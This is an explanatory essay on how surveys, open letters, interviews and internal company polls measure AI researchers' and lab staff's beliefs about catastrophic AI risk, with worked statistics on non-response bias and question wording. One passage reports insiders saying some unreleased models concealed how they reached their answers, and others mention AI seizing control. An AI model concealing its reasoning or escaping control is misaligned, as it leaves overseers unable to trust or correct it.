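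Playtech doesn't say how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people it invited. That matters more than the small sample, because a link on social media would reach different people from an invitation sent to researchers whose papers were chosen at random.

Cybernews' 55% and AI Impacts' 34% are hard to compare because the polls reached different people and asked different questions. Cybernews asked what should happen to frontier systems, while AI Impacts asked which overall pace would make people most optimistic. Many researchers may have changed their minds between the polls, but the difference between the two figures isn't enough to show it. Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace less than three weeks before the Cybernews poll began. In 2024, UCL asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025), but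 someone who likes the current pace could also disagree.

The Cybernews poll is more useful for showing which beliefs can go together. Of its 103 respondents, 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Those answers are consistent if a respondent expects the breakthrough within five years, though they are odd if the respondent believes that AGI already exists.

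### How far off could the results be?

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. The response rate alone determines how large this error can be.

Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 people, 100 reply, and 60 of those hold some view. If none of the 900 others hold it, the share among everyone invited is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If all 900 hold it, the share is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. In general, with a response rate r and a share p among respondents, the share among those invited lies between

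r × p and r × p + (1 − r).

The distance between these bounds is 1 − r, whatever the respondents said. With a 10% response rate it is always 90 percentage points.

In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of the answers put the risk at 10% or more, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. The UCL survey has wider bounds, although it had almost three times as many respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people invited. Of these respondents, 9% think the risks outweigh the benefits, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.4% to 96%. No one can calculate such bounds for the AAAI and Cybernews polls without knowing how many people were invited.

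A bigger survey doesn't narrow the bounds if the response rate stays the same. If AI Impacts had written to ten times as many people and received ten times as many replies, the bounds would still be 90 points apart. AI Impacts also wrongly calls its latest round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. UCL had collected more than 4,000 answers the summer before, and AI Impacts' own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

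The bounds are so wide because they allow for absurd cases, such as every worried researcher replying and no unworried one doing so. Christiano asked a critic of the 2023 round how large the bias was likely to be, which is a more useful question. One way to approach it is to calculate how much more likely worried researchers, meaning those who put the risk at 10% or more, would have to be to reply. If they make up 51% of respondents but only 40% of all invitees, they must have been about 1.6 times as likely to reply as the others. If their true share is 30%, the ratio is 2.4, and if it is 10%, the ratio is more than nine. A ratio of 1.6 seems quite possible, while one above nine seems hard to believe. Bias in the other direction is also possible. If the true share is 70%, unworried researchers must have been about 2.2 times as likely to reply.

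Critics disagree about which direction of bias is more likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round may have been biased towards an alarmist view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be right, since a person who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to be both excited and afraid.

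Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how attendees at a Harvard University event on AI risk answered a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so they were not a random sample. But the populations, wording and year also differed, so self-selection explains only part of the gap.

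### What narrows the bounds

To get below 90 points, a researcher has to add information or assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

She can start by comparing respondents with non-respondents on things she knows about both, such as country, seniority or number of citations. AI Impacts did this for its 2023 round and found that most groups replied at similar rates. Similar rates are reassuring only if these characteristics are related to the opinions being surveyed. Age and gender explained almost none of the differences in perceived risk among the researchers Bao surveyed, so a sample could match the invitation list on both and still contain far too many worried people.

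Weighting uses the same information to correct the results. Suppose 40% of the people on a list work in industry but only 20% of the respondents do, and that 30% of industry respondents and 50% of academic respondents hold some view. The raw share is 46%. Giving industry answers more weight, so that they make up 40% of the total, lowers it to 42%. The correction assumes that industry researchers who reply hold similar views to those who don't, and that assumption is in doubt.

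Late answers can also hint at what non-respondents think, because people who respond only after a second reminder almost didn't respond and may resemble those who never did. If 60% of the first replies express a view, 52% of those after one reminder and 46% of those after two, the share among the majority who never reply is probably lower still. UCL sent two reminders over a month and could have made this comparison. O'Donovan and colleagues report neither the comparison nor any weighting, and they accept that their sample probably has some self-selection bias. They did find no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest, but they checked this to make comparisons with the British public fairer.

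Surveyors can also leave the topic out of the invitation, so that people can't decide whether to take part based on their views about it. The name "Expert Survey on Progress in AI" doesn't reveal that the survey asks about extinction. But an invited researcher who looks up AI Impacts will quickly find its articles on the subject, and by the fourth round many would have known the topic already. Grace mentions in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the first round became the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017.

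Respondents who skipped the extinction question seem to have little effect on the result. If all 1,580 respondents saw one of its three versions, 91 left it blank. The share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more would be 48% if all 91 had answered below 10%, and 54% if all 91 had answered 10% or more. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from people who never opened the questionnaire.

The surest remedy is a higher response rate. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and offering each a much larger payment, such as $100. UCL, by contrast, paid its respondents nothing. If half of those invited accepted, the payments would total $200,000 and the bounds would be 50 points apart instead of 90. If 60% of respondents then held a view, between 30% and 80% of those invited would hold it. That range is still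 wide, but its lower end is five times as high as before.

None of these methods, including weighting by citations, can correct for the absence of people who were never on the list. If a company stops publishing, its researchers drop out of both the AI Impacts and UCL sampling frames.

### Are AI researchers experts on AI risk?

Even if a survey reached everyone who publishes on AI, a minister might still ask why their views on extinction should count for more than anyone else's.

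Any forecast of AI risk depends on technical judgments about how quickly AI systems will improve, whether they will pursue goals of their own and whether methods of controlling them will keep working. The case for surveying AI researchers is that they build and test such systems, so they know more about these questions than most people do. But according to Portfolio, AI Impacts warns that even expert opinions may be inaccurate when the risk has no precedent.

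O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as having privileged access to the truth. They cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed, and argue that asking for a probability conceals this uncertainty. That is a fair criticism of single probabilities, but they go too far when they write that this approach reveals very little about the diversity among researchers. In AI Impacts' distribution, half of the answers were below 10% and a quarter were 25% or more, which is evidence that researchers' views vary widely.

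Field found that many AI experts know little about research on AI safety, which raises a different objection. O'Donovan and colleagues would broaden the discussion to include the public, whereas Field's argument suggests consulting people who have studied the dangers. Those people often chose the subject because they were already worried, so relying on them would address the lack of knowledge but introduce selection bias.

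The UCL team has another reason for surveying AI researchers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the answers are valuable for showing how the people closest to AI, and most influential in steering it, perceive its risks, rather than as predictions. Researchers don't need to be expert forecasters for this purpose, but the sampling frame matters even more. The people who steer the most capable systems increasingly work at a few companies, while more than three quarters of UCL's respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

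Separating the parts of the forecast removes much of the disagreement. Publishing on AI is good evidence that someone can judge whether a training method works. It is weaker evidence that they can judge whether a dangerous system could be kept under control, and hardly any evidence that they know how governments would react to one. Because a probability of extinction combines all three judgments, surveys could ask about each separately and report the answers of people who have studied that question alongside everyone else's. AI Impacts took a small step in this direction in 2016, when it asked researchers how much they had thought about when human-level AI would arrive.

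## What can be known about the beliefs of staff at AI companies?

AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, and nobody has published a survey of a random sample of lab staff. Anyone studying their beliefs has to rely on substitutes such as open letters, interviews, an anonymous questionnaire and internal company polls, each of which reaches some staff much more easily than others.

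### Why there is no random sample

A random sample needs a list to draw from, and AI companies don't publish their staff directories. A researcher could piece together a list from networking sites and the author lines of papers, but it would miss people who keep no public profile or work on things the company doesn't publish.

Confidentiality makes it harder for staff to answer questions about their beliefs. Someone who has tested an unreleased model may base a forecast on results they aren't allowed to discuss. Invited outsiders also work under such restrictions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, signed a nondisclosure agreement before it assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the assessment. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses both facts and adds that Anthropic redacted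 nothing.

Many lab staff also own shares in their employer, so bad publicity can cost them money. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' vested equity at risk unless they promised not to criticise the company. Staff with valuable shares have a reason to be careful in public, whatever they think in private.

Finally, staff may fear being identified. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, followed up six people who had done so under their own names. AIWI (2026) found that three had founded organisations that work on AI accountability and one still worked for the company concerned. Another had won a legal case but couldn't find work. AIWI also counted sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders had raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Six people are too few to estimate the risk of speaking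 up, but reading about the one who couldn't find work may still deter other employees.

### What signatures can show

The largest body of evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement for employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of its list of signatories on 28 July 2026, when it had 867 named and 267 anonymous entries, or 1,134 in total.

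| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

These percentages describe the list, not the companies. To know what share of a company's staff signed, we need its headcount on that day. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of one of Anthropic's research teams, gives the company's staff as "more than 2,000". That figure predates the list, and Anthropic has probably grown since. If it had at least 2,000 employees in July, the 533 signatories were at most 27% of them. With 4,000 employees, they would have been 13%.

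Even an exact headcount wouldn't establish what share of Google and Meta's relevant staff signed, because it isn't clear which employees to count. The Google signatories include researchers at DeepMind and someone who handles security for media customers of Google Cloud. Meta's include a content producer and an engineer from Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. Dividing Meta's 62 signatories by all its employees would give a tiny share, and dividing by only the staff who train AI models would give a much larger one, but not all 62 train models.

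Signatures show only the minimum level of support. If 533 people at Anthropic signed and meant it, at least 533 people there supported the text. The true number could be higher, because an employee who didn't sign may never have seen the statement, may have agreed with its aim but disliked a sentence, may have thought it too weak, or may avoid open letters on principle.

The share of staff who sign a statement equals the share who support it multiplied by the fraction of supporters who sign. If Anthropic had 4,000 employees, 13% of them signed. Support would then have been about 20% if two thirds of supporters signed, or about 80% if one in six did. We can't tell from the list alone which is closer to the truth. An opposing letter would help, because its signatures would give a minimum for opposition and therefore a maximum for support. If 400 of the 4,000 had signed one, support could have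 been no higher than 90%.

The floor depends on the entries being genuine and on people having signed because they agreed. A reader who doesn't know how the organisers checked anonymous signatories could leave them out and use 867 as the minimum for all companies together. People's reasons for signing are less clear because senior figures signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their presence makes signing safer, which should bring in supporters who would otherwise have kept quiet, but it may also bring in people who want to please their managers. Even with executives on the list, almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous.

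The list of signatories also doesn't show that worry is more common at Anthropic than at Meta. A statement spreads through friends and team chats, so more people will sign at a company where it starts early or where many people already talk about safety. And the statement was about how fast to develop AI, so signing it expresses a policy preference rather than a forecast of catastrophe.

### People who agree to talk

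An interview reveals more of what a person thinks than a signature does. In September 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

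Palisade says its sample is not representative. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews by then. Only one of those 12 interviewees had worked for Anthropic, and he had left. Palisade also told readers it broadly agreed with Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic Chivers had reported earlier that month. Staff who think talk of extinction is nonsense would have had little reason to accept an invitation from Palisade.

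The videos are better evidence about people's reasons. Nanda said he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe that his work reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic employee, left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. People with similar fears can therefore make opposite choices about their jobs, so researchers can't use resignations to count who is worried. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of DeepMind tells viewers to be wary of what she says because the lab pays her, a difficulty that applies to all such testimony.

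Off-the-record conversations can reveal beliefs that people wouldn't put in a letter. The journalist Jasmine Sun attends parties and conferences in Silicon Valley and interviews people there in confidence. She told Qureshi about a man who thought that superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than humans did, but said she didn't think this belief was common in the labs. Her impression is informed, because she has met many lab staff, but nobody has counted how many of them hold this belief.

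News reports that rely on unnamed insiders have the same weakness. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources when it reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether unreleased models were safe to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training halted. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii responded that the alarm was nearly universal. Two dozen people would be about 1% of Anthropic's staff alone, even at the older headcount.

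The same sources said that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers. A few reliable witnesses can be enough to establish this, because it either happened in a test or it didn't, but they can't establish what share of their colleagues are alarmed.

Some of the same people appear in more than one of the letters, videos and press reports, so these are not independent sources. Nanda, Phuong and Coxon all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Coxon more than a month before he resigned. So did Evan Hubinger, Andreas Kirsch and Julie Steele, whose warnings appeared in the press that September. Counting each appearance separately would count these people two or three times.

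### An anonymous questionnaire

AIWI has tried to reach staff who don't want to appear in public. Its online questionnaire, developed with Coventry University, is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questionnaire has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work, and AIWI advises them to use a personal device on a private network.

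An anonymous survey of AI company staff has to exclude outsiders without identifying respondents. AIWI distributes its questionnaire through channels that give it some idea of who is responding. It includes trivial questions about the industry that only someone inside these organisations should be able to answer, and it checks for contradictory answers and unusual ways of moving through the form. AIWI says that it collects no metadata, but it also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but employees worried about being identified might want it to say so explicitly.

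Outsiders can also make up a large share of the sample even if a quiz stops most of them. Suppose 200 real employees respond and 1,000 outsiders try to. If the quiz stops 95% of the outsiders, the remaining 50 make up a fifth of the final sample. Former employees and contractors would find the quiz easier than other outsiders would.

AIWI has promised a report on the results. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from raising them, how companies evaluate them and which channels exist for disclosure. They don't include a forecast of catastrophe, so the report couldn't show how many lab staff expect a disaster. It could show, for instance, that many respondents don't trust their company's internal channels, which would help explain why lab staff are hard to survey. The questionnaire has no sampling frame, so nobody can calculate a response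 rate, and respondents who leave out their employer can't be weighted by company.

The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes earlier research in which the initiative surveyed employees of leading developers and talked to more than 100 governance researchers about the barriers whistleblowers face.

### Polls that companies run on their own staff

AI companies have staff directories, and Anthropic has polled employees about its models since at least May 2025. Anthropic publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a section called "Internal model use survey", and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a similar one. In these polls, Anthropic asks employees what a model can do, and it uses their answers to decide how dangerous the model could be.

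The best-documented poll concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of a series of increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to judge whether the model was close to automating AI research, which could have called for stricter safeguards. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

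The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged the other five directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

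METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It wrote that an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. It expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR had seen only summaries of the messages but had no reason to think they had put strong pressure on anyone.

Even if every message had been neutral, the follow-up would be a problem because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose ten of the 16 respondents thought replacement unlikely and six thought it likely, but five misread the question. Two of the ten chose a higher answer by mistake, and three of the six chose the lowest. The first count would be 11 to 5, as Anthropic's was. Following up only the five people who gave higher answers would correct the two mistakes among them and change the count to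 13 to 3. Following up everyone would change it to the true figure, 10 to 6. Checking only the higher answers can correct only errors that overstate risk, so it biases the result toward lower risk.

The answer options hide even more about what the staff believed. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague, all would have ticked the lowest box. A reader would probably infer that they were confident it could not, when they thought it was almost as likely as not. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

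The wording may also have influenced people's answers. The poll's title mentioned ASL-4, the next level up, and staff read in the first line that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought that this could lead people to understate what the model could do. Based on its randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people are good at judging how AI affects their own work.

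Sixteen people are too few to rule out much. If Anthropic had picked them at random, and none of the 15 who gave a clear answer thought replacement likely, as many as 18% of the staff could still have thought so. (With a true share of 18%, a random group of 15 would contain no such person about one time in twenty.) The original answers, in which 5 out of 16 thought so, would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 11% to 59%. And a group that a company chooses for its knowledge of a model isn't random. METR asked Anthropic for more detail on what access the participants had had to Opus 4.6, and for how long.

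METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on evidence other than the poll, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report of such automation during months of public use. The poll's conclusion was probably right, but the poll alone would have been weak support for it.

A later poll was harder to assess because Anthropic disclosed less about it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview appeared to claim that the model made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that outsiders didn't know what the question was or how long people had spent on it. "Four times as productive" could mean that the model is as useful as having everyone work at four times their normal speed, or that employees would need four times as long to do this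 week's tasks without AI. The second claim is much weaker, since nobody would have bothered with some of those tasks without AI. The post's guess for the true figure, in the first sense, was about 1.5.

Redwood Research wanted an outside organisation to survey staff, managers and executives. It was less interested in an unbiased sample than in employees who had thought carefully about the different meanings of productivity. That preference makes sense for finding out how much the model helps, but a survey of what lab staff believe would be incomplete without those who haven't thought about the question.

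### Specialists at a meeting

Journalists sometimes use the views of AI safety specialists as a stand-in for those of lab staff. In an early survey of such specialists in 2023, GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how the companies should manage risk. Fifty-one replied, a response rate of 55%, which is more than five times the rate AI Impacts achieved. But GovAI had chosen whom to ask, so even if everyone had replied, the survey would have covered only those 92 people.

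The 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees in February, and 59 agreed to have their answers made public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

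Those figures are well above the median of 10% and mean of 18% in the AI Impacts survey, but the questions differed. The summit's question had a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it wasn't limited to catastrophes caused by AI, which should raise them. One attendee said most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

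One critic argued that the organisers of an event had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled the attendees, and then presented the result as what leaders in the field agree on. The critic thought the cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk, and the published results had already included a warning that the respondents were self-selected. But the organiser thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because attendees' votes soon determined which ones were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them. The organiser concluded from the survey that these leaders held a wide range of views.

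The organiser's reply about the memos is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the objection to the guest list. People who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it and would have had little reason to attend. The range of 5% to 95% shows real disagreement among the attendees, but not how their views compare with anyone else's, including those of lab staff.

The summit's organisers also asked attendees whether people trying to prevent existential catastrophes should devote more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for AI systems seizing control against human wishes was −0.14, close to no change, but this average conceals a split. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

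Some of the split may come from the question's wording. The critic suspected that some attendees thought the question was about dividing a fixed budget, while others wanted to spend more on everything.

### What a better survey would look like

An outside body, such as a university or a national statistics office, could draw a random sample from each company's staff directory. The companies would have to hand over the directories, but they wouldn't see who was selected or how anyone answered. They would also have no say over the wording of the questions, no right to contact respondents about their answers and no veto over the results.

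Each person sampled could receive a single-use code. One office would record which codes had been used, to send reminders and calculate the response rate, and a separate office would store the answers without names. The codes would verify respondents without a quiz, because only people in the directory would get one. Reminders and paid time to answer would raise the response rate, which matters more here than a larger sample.

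Results by team would be especially useful, because they would show whether worry is confined to safety staff, but they could also expose individuals' answers. Anthropic's societal impacts team had nine members when *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* described it. If all nine gave the same answer, publishing the team's result would reveal what each of them thought. The surveyors would have to merge small teams into larger groups. They would also have to avoid publishing a company's total alongside the results of every team except one, because anybody could then work out the missing team's result by subtraction.

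For the most sensitive questions, surveyors could use randomised response. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can then tell what an individual "yes" means, but surveyors can still estimate the overall share. If 60% of all respondents say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 percentage points. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the staff hold the view. This method is less precise than asking directly. With 400 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten points instead of four.

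A survey should ask separately about beliefs that the substitutes for a survey combine. One question could ask for the probability of a defined catastrophe by a given date, with any percentage allowed. Others could ask whether current methods can control a more capable model and whether the company should slow down. If the surveyors repeated the questions every six months, readers could also see whether lab staff had changed their views or whether more of those already worried had started to speak out.

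## How much do the wording of a question and the choice of average change the result?

Even a perfect random sample of lab staff would give different results depending on how the surveyors worded the questions and averaged the answers. AI Impacts has measured the effect of wording among AI researchers by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question, so a large difference between the answers must come from the wording. Non-response bias affects this comparison less than it affects other survey results, because people mostly decide whether to take part before they know which version they will get.

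### Every task or every occupation

In each round, AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance, with the latest figures as Portfolio reports them:

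| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the latest round, the forecast date differed by 56 years depending on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. By comparison, the date for tasks moved by 17 years between 2022 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

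Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reprints both definitions, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The later date should therefore not include the time companies need to adopt the technology, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the occupation question as including it. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction.

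The questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, and thinking about a surgeon's work, for example, may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asked whether researchers really expected AI to be better than people at everything generations before it could do every job. He suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard. Different people gave the two dates, so no individual researcher has to hold both views. But the questions were assigned at random, so the typical researcher would apparently have given either date, depending on which question they got.

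Articles that cited the 2023 results gave the earlier date, for tasks, more often than the later one, for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 of these articles and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the answer format. Half of the respondents named a year for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave a probability for each of three dates. People with settled beliefs would give consistent answers in either format.

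Asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the forecast time in the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski published. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years.

The answers about retail salespeople show the same pattern. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do this job by 2043 was 50%. Among those who named a year for a 50% chance, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Perhaps naming a year makes people imagine the technology arriving, which makes it seem closer, but the experiment can't show whether this is why.

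AI Impacts combined the two halves of its sample before calculating its headline dates, so the 2047 date from its 2023 survey lies between the answers to two different questions.

### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts' extinction question has three versions. In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances." In another, it is human inability to control advanced AI. The third is the general version with a 100-year limit.

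In 2023, the median was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for the third. AI Impacts lists the medians in an order that implies the 10% belongs to the version about control. If so, the answers were inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction, and it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. A specific route to disaster may be easier to imagine than an unspecified one. Because people prefer round numbers, a small shift in their estimates can also double the median.

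AI Impacts cautiously concludes from the three versions that the median researcher's answer to the general question should be at least 5%, because a person who puts the risk at 5% within 100 years must put it at 5% or more with no time limit. That seems right as a description of how researchers answer such questions.

The wording matters more for claims about a majority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the latest round, the mean for all three versions together was almost the same as for the general version alone, so the other two must have averaged about 18%, but one could have been well above that and the other well below.

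Individual forecasts differ even more in what they assume. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers the next decade, while Geoffrey Irving's 50% had no deadline in the interview. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought such measures had a 50% chance of happening and would remove the danger completely, his overall estimate would be 35%.

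### Do the questions assume too much?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Some also required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher believes.

This objection applies to the question in which people divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. She would answer 5%, although she thinks there is only a 2% chance that the machines will exist and the outcome will be extremely bad. The extinction questions don't assume that the machines will exist, so she could answer 2% there.

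In 2023, the median was 5% for both the question with the assumption and the general extinction question, so the assumption doesn't explain the headline figure. Either most respondents thought such machines were almost certain to exist eventually, or they didn't pay much attention to the assumption.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. The answers are hard to interpret without these details. But a question that named one mechanism would leave out the others, and the version about control suggests that naming a cause can also raise the answers.

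Katja Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts adds that people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. The reply justifies asking the question, but Dietterich also doubted that respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and they didn't have to support their numbers. It takes much less evidence to refute the claim that nobody is worried than to establish that the risk is 10%.

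Another criticism is that asking about extinction at all makes people take it more seriously. AI Impacts could test this with its existing data, because half of respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. If the order matters, the two halves should give different probabilities.

### One in twenty or one in twenty million?

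People who think a risk is tiny have trouble saying so in whole percentages. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million must choose either 0%, which means impossible, or 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried another format in 2023. According to AI Impacts, FRI first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual prompt. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

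FRI changed the answer format and gave examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Examples can also mislead, because people who have just read about lightning may choose a number close to the odds given for it. They might have answered quite differently after reading that a game of Russian roulette kills one player in six. A better experiment would test percentages and "1 in X" odds, each with and without examples, in four separate groups.

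AI Impacts doubts that its respondents who answered 5% meant something far lower. People who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would have written 0% or 1%. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would also be unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI had had more time to compare extinction with other unlikely events, but they gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

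These arguments are fairly convincing for the middle of the distribution, but not for its lower end. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. So about a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and AI Impacts accepts that many such answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. The usual format can't distinguish a researcher who thinks the risk is 1% from one who considers the whole idea absurd.

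### What people mean by "10%"

All three of those quartiles are round numbers. If people round to the nearest 5%, an answer of 10% stands for anything from 7.5% to 12.5%. If they jump from 10% straight to 20%, it can stand for anything up to 15%. An answer of 50% is even harder to interpret, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea.

Ten percent may also have become a conventional answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models received AI Impacts' general question word for word. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement with the researchers may only show how often people write "10%" on this subject.

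Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. Axios likewise says that such figures, when used inside the labs, may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Lay readers are more likely to think of a plane or a drug, where engineers and doctors can count failures and a 10% risk of death would be outrageous.

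A lay reader is right to treat a researcher's 10% like any other 10%. A probability based on little evidence may change more when new evidence arrives than one based on crash counts, but that doesn't make it smaller. Researchers who wouldn't act on their 10% as they would on any other 10% should give a different number or a range.

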